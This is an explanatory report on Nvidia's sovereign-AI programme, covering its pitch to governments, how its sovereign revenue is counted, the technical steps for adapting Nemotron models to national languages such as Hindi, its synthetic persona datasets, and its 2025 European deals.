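# Nvidia's sovereign-AI program: national models and compute for governments

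## What Nvidia offers governments and how it argues for it

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors used to train and run large AI models. Its biggest customers are hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, that run cloud services on a global scale. It also works with governments, and says it has done so since 2019. It tells them that a country should have its own data centres and language models, and offers to supply most of what that requires.

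Nvidia usually calls the goal sovereign AI. Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, an early 2024 post on the company's blog, defined it as a nation's capability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". This definition depends on where the AI is produced and who does the work, but not on where the chips and software come from or who could switch the system off, so a country that buys every component from Nvidia can still qualify. Others define the term by who controls the system, which is a harder standard to meet.

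### The parts of the offer

The core product is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. AI developers need GPUs to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. The total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is called the model's training compute. Running the finished model to answer questions, called inference, takes far less arithmetic per answer but continues for as long as people use the model.

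Governments seldom want chips alone, and Nvidia prefers to sell them an "AI factory", its name for a data centre built to train and run AI models. Lee described an early example at the French cloud company Scaleway, which was installing 127 Nvidia servers with a total of 1,016 H100 GPUs, along with Nvidia's networking and business software. Plans have since grown, and in July 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced an AI factory for the Japanese company Noetra with 27,500 GPUs of the newer Rubin generation and 140 megawatts of capacity.

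Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt has more than doubled since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, put it at roughly $18 billion for Hopper and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. It rose partly because Nvidia now also supplies the central processors and more of the networking. At the Vera Rubin rate, a 140-megawatt site would bring Nvidia about $5.6 billion, though this is a rough guide and not a contract price.

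Nvidia also offers governments NeMo, a software toolkit for preparing data, training and adapting language models, and filtering their prompts and answers. The filtering relies partly on guard models, which are separate classifiers that label each prompt or answer as safe or unsafe so that a system can block the unsafe ones.

A country also needs a model to start from, and few can afford to train a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Nvidia therefore publishes Nemotron, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on their own machines and change. A national team can adapt one through continued pretraining, which is further training on a large body of new text, for instance in the national language. The result is a national model, one built or adapted for a single country's languages and institutions, usually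 with state support. Adapting a model this way takes a fraction of the compute needed to train one from scratch.

Nvidia pitches its open models directly to states, and addressed a July 2026 post about them to "Enterprises and Nations". According to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the November results call, Kress described Nemotron as the most widely used American open model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Kress also said that Nvidia had signed an agreement in September to buy Hugging Face, the site where more than 18 million developers share open models. If that purchase closes, Nvidia will own the main site where countries choose their base models, including those made by its competitors. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and then-chief executive, told analysts in August that nearly all open models run on Nvidia hardware, so a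 government that prefers a French or Chinese base model to Nemotron probably remains a customer.

Finally, Nvidia helps countries train developers and build up local start-ups and research groups through AI Nations, the initiative it dates to 2019. Lee mentioned work with leading universities in India and help with retraining the workforce in Japan. This is presumably the cheapest part of the offer, and it may be the most durable, because developers who learn on Nvidia's tools tend to write software for Nvidia's chips. Kress told investors that the company can connect a new data centre with demand from its existing developers.

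### Huang's argument

Huang made the best-known version of this case in February 2024 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, in conversation with Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' AI minister. Huang said that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. According to Nvidia's account of the talk, he described such AI as something that "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Al Olama asked what Huang would do as the leader of a developing nation. Huang stressed building infrastructure and said he would begin by putting the culture's language and data into a large language model, which he called "not that costly" and not that hard. In the technical press, AIwire's *Nvidia CEO Calls for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2024) covered his message. Huang had by then met leaders in seven countries in six months, including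 Canada and Vietnam.

Huang has also made an economic argument, reported by VentureBeat, that countries cannot afford to export their knowledge and culture and have somebody else sell AI back to them. Exporters of raw materials have long made a similar complaint, and Huang made the comparison explicit in January 2026. Speaking with Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called language and culture a country's "fundamental natural resource". New Kerala's *Jensen Huang Urges Nations to Build Sovereign AI to Protect Culture* (2026) reports that he also described AI as infrastructure, like the roads and electricity that every country has, and said open models have made it feasible for countries to build their own AI, which they once had to import.

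This argument relies mostly on comparing a country's data to a natural resource, and the comparison is weaker than it sounds because text, unlike exported oil, remains available to the country. If a foreign company trains a model on Hindi newspapers, an Indian team can still train on the same newspapers. A country that imports the finished model does give up the profit on it and a say in how it handles the country's language, history and law. Those losses are real, especially for small languages that foreign developers have little commercial reason to work on. They are reasons to have a local model, but a team can make one by adapting an open model on a modest cluster or rented machines, without a local data centre of tens of thousands of GPUs.

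The comparison with infrastructure only partly supports the case for domestic hardware. Roads have to be where the drivers are, but many countries buy electricity from their neighbours. Legal control is a better reason, because data and models on domestic machines come under domestic courts and regulators. This matters for sensitive data such as health records and tax files. Legal control justifies enough capacity to run models on such data but not, by itself, enough to train large models.

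Huang advises countries to rent AI as well as build their own. At Davos he praised Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, and said that Nvidia uses it throughout the company. On the August call he said that one should rent strong intelligence wherever one can, while every major company and "surely every country" needs to build its own AI for its special domains, on open models. This advice is more modest and more sensible than the Dubai slogan. A country that followed it would keep renting its most capable AI from abroad and would own specialised models to use alongside it.

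Huang's "not that costly" claim has held up less well. It may still be true of adapting a model, but his own later figures suggest otherwise for the infrastructure he recommended in the same answer. In August 2026 he put the full investment in a gigawatt of AI data centre at $60 billion, up from perhaps $30 billion five years earlier.

### The five-element strategy of July 2026

In July 2026, just before a United Nations AI summit in Geneva, the company turned the argument into something closer to a checklist. Nvidia's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities* names five ingredients of a national AI strategy:

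1. An "AI imperative": the government accepts that domestic AI is critical to growth, national security, culture and innovation, and wants it trustworthy and in line with local policy.
2. A workforce with AI skills, from school science lessons to applied work in industry, plus basic AI literacy for everyone else.
3. Models and data: language models that local teams train or fine-tune on local data and run on local infrastructure, "subject only to local laws".
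4. An ecosystem of local investors, developers, scientists, entrepreneurs, business customers and public bodies.
5. AI factories, which Nvidia here describes as locally owned, operated and governed clouds for training and inference, and which it thinks work best as public-private partnerships.

The first ingredient gives governments a reason to buy, and Nvidia sells or gives away something towards each of the other four. *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) notes that the trend means a growing market for Nvidia's chips and software. A national programme plainly needs skills, data and local customers, so Nvidia's commercial interest does not make the list wrong. But the strategy sets no budget, no amount of computing power and no standard for how capable a national model ought to be, so a government cannot tell from it whether it needs a thousand GPUs or thirty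 thousand.

The phrase about local laws is also an overstatement, because American law applies too. For many destinations, Nvidia can ship its advanced chips only with an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department.

Nvidia's examples of success are more modest than the rhetoric around them. In the most precise example, Nvidia says that AI agents from ThinkDeep cut the time for a document search at France's economy and finance ministry from two days to two minutes and saved €2 million for 10,000 employees. That is €200 per employee. It is a useful office tool, but nothing in the description suggests that it needed a French language model.

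Much of the July text is revised from Lee's 2024 post, but it no longer contains the word "sovereign". Lee wrote that nations invest in infrastructure to "control their own data", while in the July version they do so to "protect and use" it. Nvidia gave no reason in the text for the change. It still used the term with investors the following month, when Kress reported on "sovereign AI".

### Who owns the data centre

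Nvidia does not run national clouds. "We don't own a cloud ourselves," Kress said in August, calling the company a neutral partner to every government and cloud operator. Someone else therefore has to buy the machines, and the July strategy describes two ways to arrange this. In some countries, a state-owned telecom company or utility helps procure and operate the AI cloud. In others, the government sponsors a local cloud company that shares its capacity between public and private users. A third arrangement relies on a national champion, a domestic company that the government favours as its main AI developer or operator. The clearest recent case is Noetra, which Japan's economy ministry supports and which Kress called the country's national AI company.

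A project labeled sovereign AI can belong to a company owned mostly by another country's government. One of Lee's first examples was a supercomputer in Italy bought by Fastweb, a subsidiary of Swisscom, whose majority owner is the Swiss government. The supercomputer was to produce the first language model trained natively in Italian.

Most of the business now goes through neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out GPU capacity. Kress said in August that Nvidia's sovereign sales run "primarily through the regional neoclouds", and explained that a country can give land and power to a regional cloud company in ways that it never would to a foreign hyperscaler. The examples included Firebird in Armenia, Cassava Technologies in Africa, Yotta in India and YTL in Malaysia. Nvidia recruits such companies, along with local investors, into a partner programme that now spans six continents, according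 to Digital Watch's *NVIDIA expands global AI Cloud network to support sovereign and agentic AI*. Kress expected Nvidia's neocloud partners, including the American ones, to have 8 gigawatts of installed capacity together by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier.

New cloud companies have trouble borrowing because lenders usually want to see one large customer committed for years, and a regional operator with many small customers cannot show one. Nvidia has begun promising to pay for part of a site's capacity whether or not anyone uses it, which gives the lender a minimum income to count on. In return, Nvidia takes a share of the operator's revenue above that minimum. Kress said Nvidia makes no loans under this scheme and is paid twice, once for the hardware and again out of the rent. By November, Nvidia's guarantees to all its customers, most of them presumably with no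 link to any government, came to $118 billion, according to 东方财富网. A government can therefore have a locally owned cloud, as the July strategy calls for, whose chip supplier also supports its borrowing and collects part of its income.

Nvidia has a strategic reason to sell to governments, because hyperscalers and the leading AI labs increasingly design their own chips. Governments, regional clouds and ordinary companies do not design chips, so they are the customers least likely to leave Nvidia. Huang told analysts that these customers "really need an entire factory platform built for them".

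### How much it earns, and what counts as sovereign

Nvidia put its sovereign AI revenue at over $30 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. That was more than triple the previous year's figure and about 14% of the company's total revenue of $215.9 billion. For the first quarter of fiscal 2027, it reported growth of over 80% from a year earlier. For the second quarter, which ended in July, chief financial officer Colette Kress reported growth of 35% from the previous quarter and said the business had more than tripled in a year, but gave no dollar figure.

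These growth rates are hard to reconcile. If sovereign revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 is set at 100, growth of 80% brings it to 180 a year later, and a further 35% brings it to 243 the next quarter. For 243 to be more than triple the year-earlier figure, revenue in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 must have been below 81. That would be a fall of about a fifth in three months, in the middle of a year when the annual total more than tripled. The timing of a few large deliveries could explain the fall, but a change in which customers Nvidia counts as sovereign would produce the same pattern.

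Nvidia's published accounts do not report sovereign AI revenue separately. They divide data-centre revenue into two categories, which in the second quarter brought in $48.7 billion from hyperscalers and $40.3 billion from "AI clouds, industrial, and enterprise" (Fortune, 2026). The second category includes sovereign customers, neoclouds and companies of all kinds. In the third quarter it brought in $47 billion, out of data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion and total revenue of $115.8 billion. 东方财富网 reports only that revenue from sovereign AI and from physical AI (robots and other machines) grew close to threefold on the year. The Chinese wording could mean nearly three times the previous year's level or nearly four.

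The bigger uncertainty is what Nvidia includes in the $30 billion. It named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources. It did not name Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, India, Japan or South Korea, where several of the largest national programmes are. One likely reason is that Nvidia books revenue when it delivers chips, which can be years after an announcement. But several of the countries it did name are also home to private neoclouds. Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam and Nscale in London, and Kress named both among the companies that Nvidia had helped to build.

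Neoclouds rent to any paying customer, and Kress attributed the growth of the mixed category partly to hyperscalers that rent neocloud capacity to supplement their own. Nvidia might therefore count an order from a Dutch or British company as sovereign even if the GPUs end up serving an American technology company. Nvidia has not explained in its reports to investors which sales it includes in the sovereign total. If it included only purchases by governments and by companies acting for them, $30 billion would be a remarkable sum for states to have spent in a year. Kress's remark that the business runs mainly through regional neoclouds suggests a looser rule, under which a buyer's address and some connection with a national programme may be enough. Until Nvidia publishes the rule, the $30 billion is better read as sales to regional customers that Nvidia associates with national AI than as government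 spending.

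## Adapting a Nemotron model to a national language

Nvidia trained its Nemotron-4 models on 8 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), of which only 20 billion, or 0.25%, were Hindi. The models could follow a question in Hindi, but often made up facts, produced meaningless sentences or slipped into English. *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus* (Joshi, Singla and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Nvidia turned a small Nemotron model into a usable Hindi one. Nvidia's technical guide for national model builders, *Building Sovereign AI Models*, covers much the same steps for any language.

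### Choosing a base model

According to the guide, a country that wants complete sovereignty should preferably train a model from scratch, because it then controls every document the model learns from. Most teams start from an existing open model instead because training from scratch is expensive. Singapore's state-funded SEA-LION project trained its first model from scratch but built its third version on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. Taiwan's TAIDE project further trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 41 billion tokens of traditional Chinese.

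*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experience with SEA-LION, says that a government that adapts an open model inherits its general abilities and still controls the adapted weights. It also warns that most "open-source" models are really open-weight models, whose makers do not fully disclose the training data. Nvidia publishes many of Nemotron's datasets and training recipes along with the weights, which is probably the best reason to choose Nemotron over a rival of similar ability. A team can also use Nemotron's architecture and data to train its own weights. TechNode Global reports that the South Korean company Naver is doing this for its next model, using the architecture and datasets of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

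The team also has to choose a model size. According to the guide, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes of GPU memory at the usual precision, plus about 2 gigabytes for each user whose conversation has reached 16,000 tokens. The guide recommends customising small models first and moving to larger ones only if the results fall short.

### Counting tokens per word

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually fill the vocabulary with the letter sequences that occur most often in their training text, which is mostly English, so an English word tends to need one token and a Hindi or Thai word several. A team should therefore measure the tokenizer's fertility, the average number of tokens per word, in its own language before training anything.

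Joshi and colleagues measured 1.7 tokens per Hindi word for Nemotron's tokenizer, 1.98 for Gemma's and 2.64 for Llama's. For a Hindi document of 1,000 words and a model that can take in 8,192 tokens at once (its context window), the figures work out as follows:

| | Nemotron | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per Hindi word | 1.7 | 1.98 | 2.64 |
| Tokens in the document | 1,700 | 1,980 | 2,640 |
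| Cost relative to Nemotron | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.55 |
| Hindi words that fit in the window | 4,819 | 4,137 | 3,103 |

The cost row assumes models of equal size, which do roughly the same amount of arithmetic per token. With Llama's tokenizer, the buyer would pay about 55% more to process each Hindi document, in both training and daily use, and the model's context window would hold 1,700 fewer words.

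Other languages fare much worse. The guide shows a Thai sentence meaning "The capital of Thailand is Bangkok", which an English tokenizer splits into 64 tokens, two for every character. A tokenizer customised for Thai splits it into nine. The gap is smaller over longer text, but the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, still uses 3.8 times as many tokens for Thai as a much smaller tokenizer trained on Thai.

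If the fertility is too high, the team can train a second tokenizer on text in the target language and merge the two vocabularies. The model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token, so the larger vocabulary requires new rows. With *N* entries in the merged vocabulary and *O* rows in the old table, the team adds ⌈*N*/*X*⌉ × *X* − *O* rows, where the brackets mean rounding up and *X* is a block size that suits the hardware, such as a multiple of 8. The new rows can start as random numbers or as the average of the old ones, and they become useful only through further training. The team can instead overwrite rare tokens with new ones, which keeps the table the same size but harms the model if too many are replaced.

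Joshi and colleagues kept Nemotron's tokenizer because its vocabulary is unusually large, at about 256,000 tokens. A vocabulary that size takes up a large share of a small model's parameters. Their Nemotron has 4.19 billion parameters, of which they count 2.6 billion as trainable. The difference of about 1.6 billion is almost exactly the size of two embedding tables with 256,000 rows each, one for input tokens and one for output tokens.

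### Collecting and translating text

The team next needs text, ideally tens of billions of tokens. The team gathers web pages, Wikipedia articles and news, repairs broken characters, discards documents in other languages, deletes duplicates and filters out spam. Nvidia's NeMo Curator software handles these steps. For many languages, the resulting dataset is still too small. FineWeb, a large open web collection, has more than 14 trillion words of English, while its multilingual successor has about 11 billion words of Hindi.

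Developers therefore translate English text. In 2024 Joshi and colleagues translated it into Hindi sentence by sentence with IndicTrans2, a specialist translation system. They then scored each document with a simple statistical model of genuine Hindi and discarded the least natural 2%.

Two years later, Nvidia and the Indian research group AI4Bharat did this on a far larger scale, as they explain in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026). For twelve of the larger languages, Google's Gemma-4-31B translates whole documents, then scores each translation out of 100 against the English original. Translations that score at least 75 go into the corpus, and the model makes one attempt to rewrite the others. For ten smaller languages, a specialist system does the translation and Gemma only scores it. The resulting corpus, which Nvidia has released, has 2.83 trillion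 tokens in India's 22 officially listed languages.

The tokenizer accounts for a good deal of that headline number. With Gemma's tokenizer, translating a document from English raises its token count by 26% in Hindi, but almost triples it in Odia and multiplies it more than seven times in Manipuri. The corpus has more than twice as many Odia tokens as Hindi tokens, though the Odia comes from slightly less English text. The total also includes some of the same material converted into Roman letters, and the languages may share source documents.

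The quality checks have gaps too. A model that grades its own translations may favour them. When the researchers planted errors, the grader was worst at noticing omissions and leftover English. Human reviewers have read only samples, beginning with 92 Hindi documents, and nobody has yet established how well the grades for the ten smaller languages match native speakers' opinions. Every document was also translated from English, and translation adds no Indian content. About two-fifths of the English text was questions and answers that a model had written from web pages.

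Nvidia reduced the compute needed for translation to 0.335 GPU-hours per million English tokens. At that rate, producing the native-script text for the twelve larger languages would take about 455,000 GPU-hours, or 19 days on 1,000 GPUs, before any checking or rewriting. Few national teams could spare that much compute, so the free corpus is a real saving for Indian developers.

### Continued pretraining and distillation

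Continued pretraining uses the same objective as the original training. The model reads a text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training reduces the next-token loss:

$$L_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *T* for the number of tokens in the text and *x*ₜ for the token at position *t*. The term *p*θ is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. If that probability was 25%, the position adds 1.39 to the sum, and if it was 90%, only 0.11.

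A model trained only on the new language soon gets worse at what it could do before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Teams therefore also train it on English, code and mathematics. The right proportion depends on the base model, and Nvidia has used mixes with between a tenth and a half of the text in the new language.

Distillation is a different way to improve a model, and it requires a larger model as a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's whole spread of probabilities, which carries more information than the single word that happened to come next. The team behind *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's latest report on the family, used this loss at each position for the smaller of the two models:

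$$L_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = 0.9\sum_{v} q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p_\theta(v)} \;-\; 0.1\,\log p_\theta(x_t)$$

The teacher gives token *v* the probability *q*(*v*) and the student gives it *p*θ(*v*). The sum runs over the teacher's 128 most likely tokens plus one entry for all the others combined, and it is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The second part is the ordinary next-token loss, which Nvidia kept at a weight of 0.1 so that the student also learns rare tokens. For the larger model, Super, Nvidia compared the two distributions in the opposite direction, from student to teacher, and blended a tenth of the student's distribution into the teacher's.

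### Instructions and preferences

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to do so on example prompts paired with good answers, using the same next-token loss. Joshi and colleagues used about 200,000 examples, all in English. Adding translated Hindi examples did not improve the results, so the ability to follow instructions seems to carry over between languages.

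The last stage trains on preferences. Each example has a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋. The team used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), whose loss for one example is:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

The reference model *p*ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Each fraction is an answer's current probability divided by its probability under that copy. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how much a given shift in the probabilities changes the loss. At the start both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, if the model makes the preferred answer four times as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely, the loss falls to 0.56.

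The Hindi team used 200,000 English examples and 60,000 translated ones here, and this time the Hindi data helped. The team also included safety examples, which was sensible because further training can weaken a model's existing refusals.

### Testing the result

Nvidia's guide recommends testing a national model on mathematics, code, translated general-knowledge tests, and questions about local history, law and customs. Tests of local knowledge matter most for a national model and are the hardest to build.

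Existing tests of national-language models contain more mistakes than their users tend to assume. Nvidia and AI4Bharat audited MILU, a test based on Indian examination questions, and deleted more than 3,500 items, most of them because part of the question was missing. Three models scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the corrected version. In IndicIFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, one of the automatic checkers replaced Indian letters with random Latin ones before counting them. Translation also adds errors, for example by weakening a "not" or "except" that determines the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. A lead of one or two points on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one national model is better than another.

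### The Hindi model of 2024

Joshi and colleagues built Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi-4B from Nemotron-Mini-4B, which Nvidia had made by cutting down and distilling a 15-billion-parameter model. They had about 40 billion tokens of real Hindi and 60 billion of synthetic Hindi, produced by translation. They also converted all of this text into Roman letters, because many people type Hindi that way, which brought the total to 220 billion tokens. They then trained the model on 400 billion tokens, half Hindi and half English, drawing more heavily on the real text than on the translations.

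Training used 128 A100s, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2020. The common rule of six operations per parameter per token puts the training compute at about 10²² FLOP, which such a cluster could complete in about a week. That much compute is within reach of a university, which fits Huang's claim that putting a language into a model is "not that costly".

| Test | Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
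| MMLU (general knowledge) | Hindi | 38.2 | 49.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Hindi | 58.3 | 78.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | Hindi | 47.9 | 65.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Hindi | 25.3 | 31.7 |
| MMLU | English | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | English | 50.9 | 46.1 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | English | 74.0 | 70.1 |
| HellaSwag | English | 75.0 | 74.6 |

The Hindi and English tests used different settings, so scores can be compared only within a row of the table. The Hindi gains are large and the English losses are modest, though the drop of almost five points on English science questions is not negligible. After instruction training, the Hindi model also did worse than its parent on two Hindi tasks, recognising paraphrases and answering questions about a given passage.

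The paper's most useful experiment separates the effect of pretraining from that of the later stages. The team fine-tuned the original model and the Hindi-pretrained one in the same way, then had GPT-4 score their answers to open questions in Hindi from 1 to 5. With English fine-tuning only, the original model scored 1.92 and the Hindi-pretrained one 3.81. Adding Hindi examples in the later stages raised the original model's score to 2.73 at best. Many earlier Indian projects had only fine-tuned a foreign model on translated instructions, and this result suggests that they skipped the most important step, pretraining in the target language. The paper also reports better factual accuracy in English, but the gain was about a tenth of a point.

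### What had changed by 2026

Nvidia's newest published adaptation was part of the training of Nemotron 3.5 Super, released in October 2026. The model has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. Nvidia first distilled it from the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra over a trillion tokens, then ran a 100-billion-token stage to strengthen its Indian languages. Ten billion of the tokens in that stage were in Indian languages, a twentieth of the number of Hindi tokens used to train the Hindi model.

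After a training stage that included a small amount of Indian-language text, the model's MILU score rose from 72.5 to 77.9, and its scores on four other tests in Indian languages rose by 5 to almost 10 points. Translation into Indian languages also improved markedly. Nvidia saw no losses across a broad set of English tests. It did not run the same stage without the Indian-language text, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than from that text.

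Experiments on a smaller Nemotron model help explain why a tenth was enough. Its average on four Indian-language tests was 45.5 at the start. Nvidia then trained it for 200 billion tokens with different shares of Indian text:

| Indian share | Indian-language tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 billion | 63.1 |
| 20% | 40 billion | 64.6 |
| 30% | 60 billion | 65.6 |

So most of the benefit came from the first 20 billion tokens. The English results were more mixed than for Super. One coding test rose by 12 to 14 points, while six of the twelve English measures fell at every share, by at most 2.6 points. Each setting had a single run, so some of these small drops may be noise.

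In the same project, replacing part of a public training mixture with Nvidia's translations raised arithmetic scores by 8 points, but raised scores on the MILU benchmark, which includes questions about India, by only 1.3. Script also affected results. A model trained on Malayalam in its own script scored 30 on arithmetic problems written in Roman letters, compared with 73 for a model whose training included romanised Malayalam. Testing only in the official script would not have revealed this problem.

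NVIDIA (2026) released a Japanese adaptation of its 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano 2 in February. The company continued pretraining the model on open Japanese sources, including Wikipedia and a library of literary texts, and mixed in Nemotron's own data to preserve the model's other skills. It then focused fine-tuning on tool use, the ability to call other software. The model ranked first among models under 10 billion parameters on Nejumi, a Japanese leaderboard of about 40 tests. Developers have taken the same approach with smaller languages. Bangor University's *Reaching Across the Isles* (2025) describes a Nemotron-based model that reasons in Welsh, which about 850,000 people in Wales speak.

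### Invented citizens: Nemotron-Personas

The tool-use examples for the Japanese model needed users with plausible requests. A language model that invents 10,000 users from nothing tends to produce the same few people over and over. Nvidia instead drew on Nemotron-Personas, a collection of about 53 million fictional people from seven countries. Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, describe how Nvidia makes them:

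1. A program draws a score for each of five personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness, from a bell curve and turns it into a short description.
2. A statistical model built from census tables and similar records draws age, sex, education, occupation, marital status and place together, so that they fit one another and no three-year-old surgeons appear.
3. A language model reads this profile and writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies.
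4. A second call to a language model turns everything into short portraits, for instance of the person as a patient, a traveller or a cook.

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) presents the open-source tool that runs these steps. The tool lets a team set a dataset's statistics before a language model generates any text.

The Japanese persona dataset has a million records, each with six personas, and covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Japan* (2025). NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Brazil* uses Brazilian census and labour data down to the municipal level. No record describes a real person, so teams avoid most of the privacy problems of real user data.

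Only the second step is based on census data. In the first, as Meyer and Corneil describe it, everyone's traits are drawn from the same distribution, whatever their age or job. Nvidia also added finer education levels, more occupations and its own assumptions about digital literacy at different ages to the official figures for Japan. Everything in the third and fourth steps is a language model's prediction of what such a person would be like. The personas are meant to make AI less American, but an American model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the cultural backgrounds for Japan and Brazil.

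*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared a national media survey in South Korea with answers from two language models playing Nemotron's Korean personas. In the real survey, 62.3% of people watched short-form video. The simulated figure was 24.8% with Google's Gemini and 47.6% with EXAONE, a Korean model, even with the sample reweighted to match the population. Both models played the same personas, so the answers depended heavily on the choice of model.

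Studies of other persona collections have found similar errors. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), the votes of simulated Americans moved further from real election results as a language model wrote more of their biographies, until every state voted Democratic. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found that several models produced far too many LGBTQ+ characters when given extreme scores on a trait called psychoticism. Nvidia's method should reduce that kind of error because it sets the main demographic facts before the language model starts writing. Stereotypes can still enter through hobbies, health and ambitions.

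These faults are tolerable in training data. A persona used to generate a practice conversation about train tickets does not need accurate viewing habits. The faults become dangerous when a ministry uses the personas in place of its citizens, for example to test a policy or to certify that a model serves every group fairly. Nvidia itself wrote in *Data for Agents* (July 2026) that persona data needs "distributional fidelity and local review".

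### What adaptation cannot add

Adaptation mostly lets a model use in one language what it can already do in another. The model's English score on the same kind of test is therefore a rough ceiling, and Super's results show how close the Indian-language stage brought it:

| Test | Indian languages, before | Indian languages, after | English | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 84.2 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 73% |
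| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 72.7 | 82.5 | 91.7 | 51% |
| MMLU-Pro (advanced knowledge and reasoning) | 51.8 | 56.8 | 76.3 | 20% |

The last column is a rough guide, because the English scores come from the finished base model and the test settings may differ. Still, the pattern is plausible. Scores on school science questions in an Indian language came close to the English scores, while four-fifths of the gap remained on the hardest questions.

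A country with a fixed budget will often do better by lightly adapting a large model than by thoroughly adapting a small one, provided it can afford to run the large one. In 2024 Google's general-purpose Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, scored 76 on the Hindi version of ARC-Challenge, against 65 for the 4-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had built for Hindi. Two years later Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 72.5 on MILU before its Indian-language training stage, while the much smaller Nemotron Nano reached 64.5 with its best data mixture after training on 45 billion tokens of Indian text. The two MILU scores cover slightly different sets of languages, but hardly different enough to explain the eight-point gap.

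A team can raise the limit on a model's ability only with a better teacher model or much more training, and both usually come from abroad. Nvidia had Ultra to distil from, and for Super's fine-tuning it also used worked solutions in mathematics and science from Kimi K3 and mathematical proofs from DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models. A government that builds on the finished version of Super therefore gets reasoning partly learned from Chinese models, even if it chose Super because it prefers an American supplier.

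When a stronger base model appears, the team has to repeat the training or fall behind. It can reuse the text it has collected, the translations it has checked and the local tests it has written, which is why the guide treats data as the lasting investment. Producing these materials depends far more on linguists, archives and native speakers than on GPUs.

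## Europe: Mistral, Deutsche Telekom and the government deals of 2025

Nvidia made its largest set of European announcements on 11 June 2025, at a conference in Paris. The two flagship projects were a computing service owned by the French AI developer Mistral and an "industrial AI cloud" in Munich run by Deutsche Telekom. Both are private, and both were running and expanding by December 2026. Several governments endorsed Nvidia's plans on the day of the announcements, but none announced that it would buy the GPUs.

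### What Nvidia announced in Paris

In its main press release, NVIDIA (2025) promised more than 3,000 exaflops of computing on Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, and the total depends heavily on how precise each operation is. Deutsche Telekom later rated its own roughly 10,000 Blackwell GPUs at up to 0.5 exaflops. At that rate, 3,000 exaflops would take 60 million GPUs. The two companies evidently counted different kinds of arithmetic, so it is safer to compare the projects by number of GPUs.

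Nvidia gave that number for three countries:

- 18,000 in France, for Mistral
- 14,000 in the United Kingdom, for the neoclouds Nebius and Nscale
- 10,000 in Germany, for the industrial cloud

In Italy, the AI company Domyn was developing a large reasoning model on its own Nvidia supercomputer, Colosseum. Nvidia did not give the supercomputer's size. In Spain, the telecom company Telefónica was testing a few hundred GPUs spread around the country. Telenor was building a new data centre in Norway, and Swisscom was launching AI services on Nvidia machines it already had. Nvidia also promised new or larger technology centres for research and training in six countries.

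Huang's ambitions for Europe went well beyond these projects. Patience (2025) reports in *NVIDIA's European AI Sovereignty Push* that Nvidia was planning 20 AI factories there, five of them on the scale of the "gigafactories" that the European Union wants to build.

### Mistral's computing service

Mistral, founded in 2023, is best known for its language models. In June 2025 it launched Mistral Compute, which rents out GPUs along with the software to train and run models on them. In its launch statement, *Mistral Compute*, the company argued that ownership of AI infrastructure should not be restricted to two or three powerful companies.

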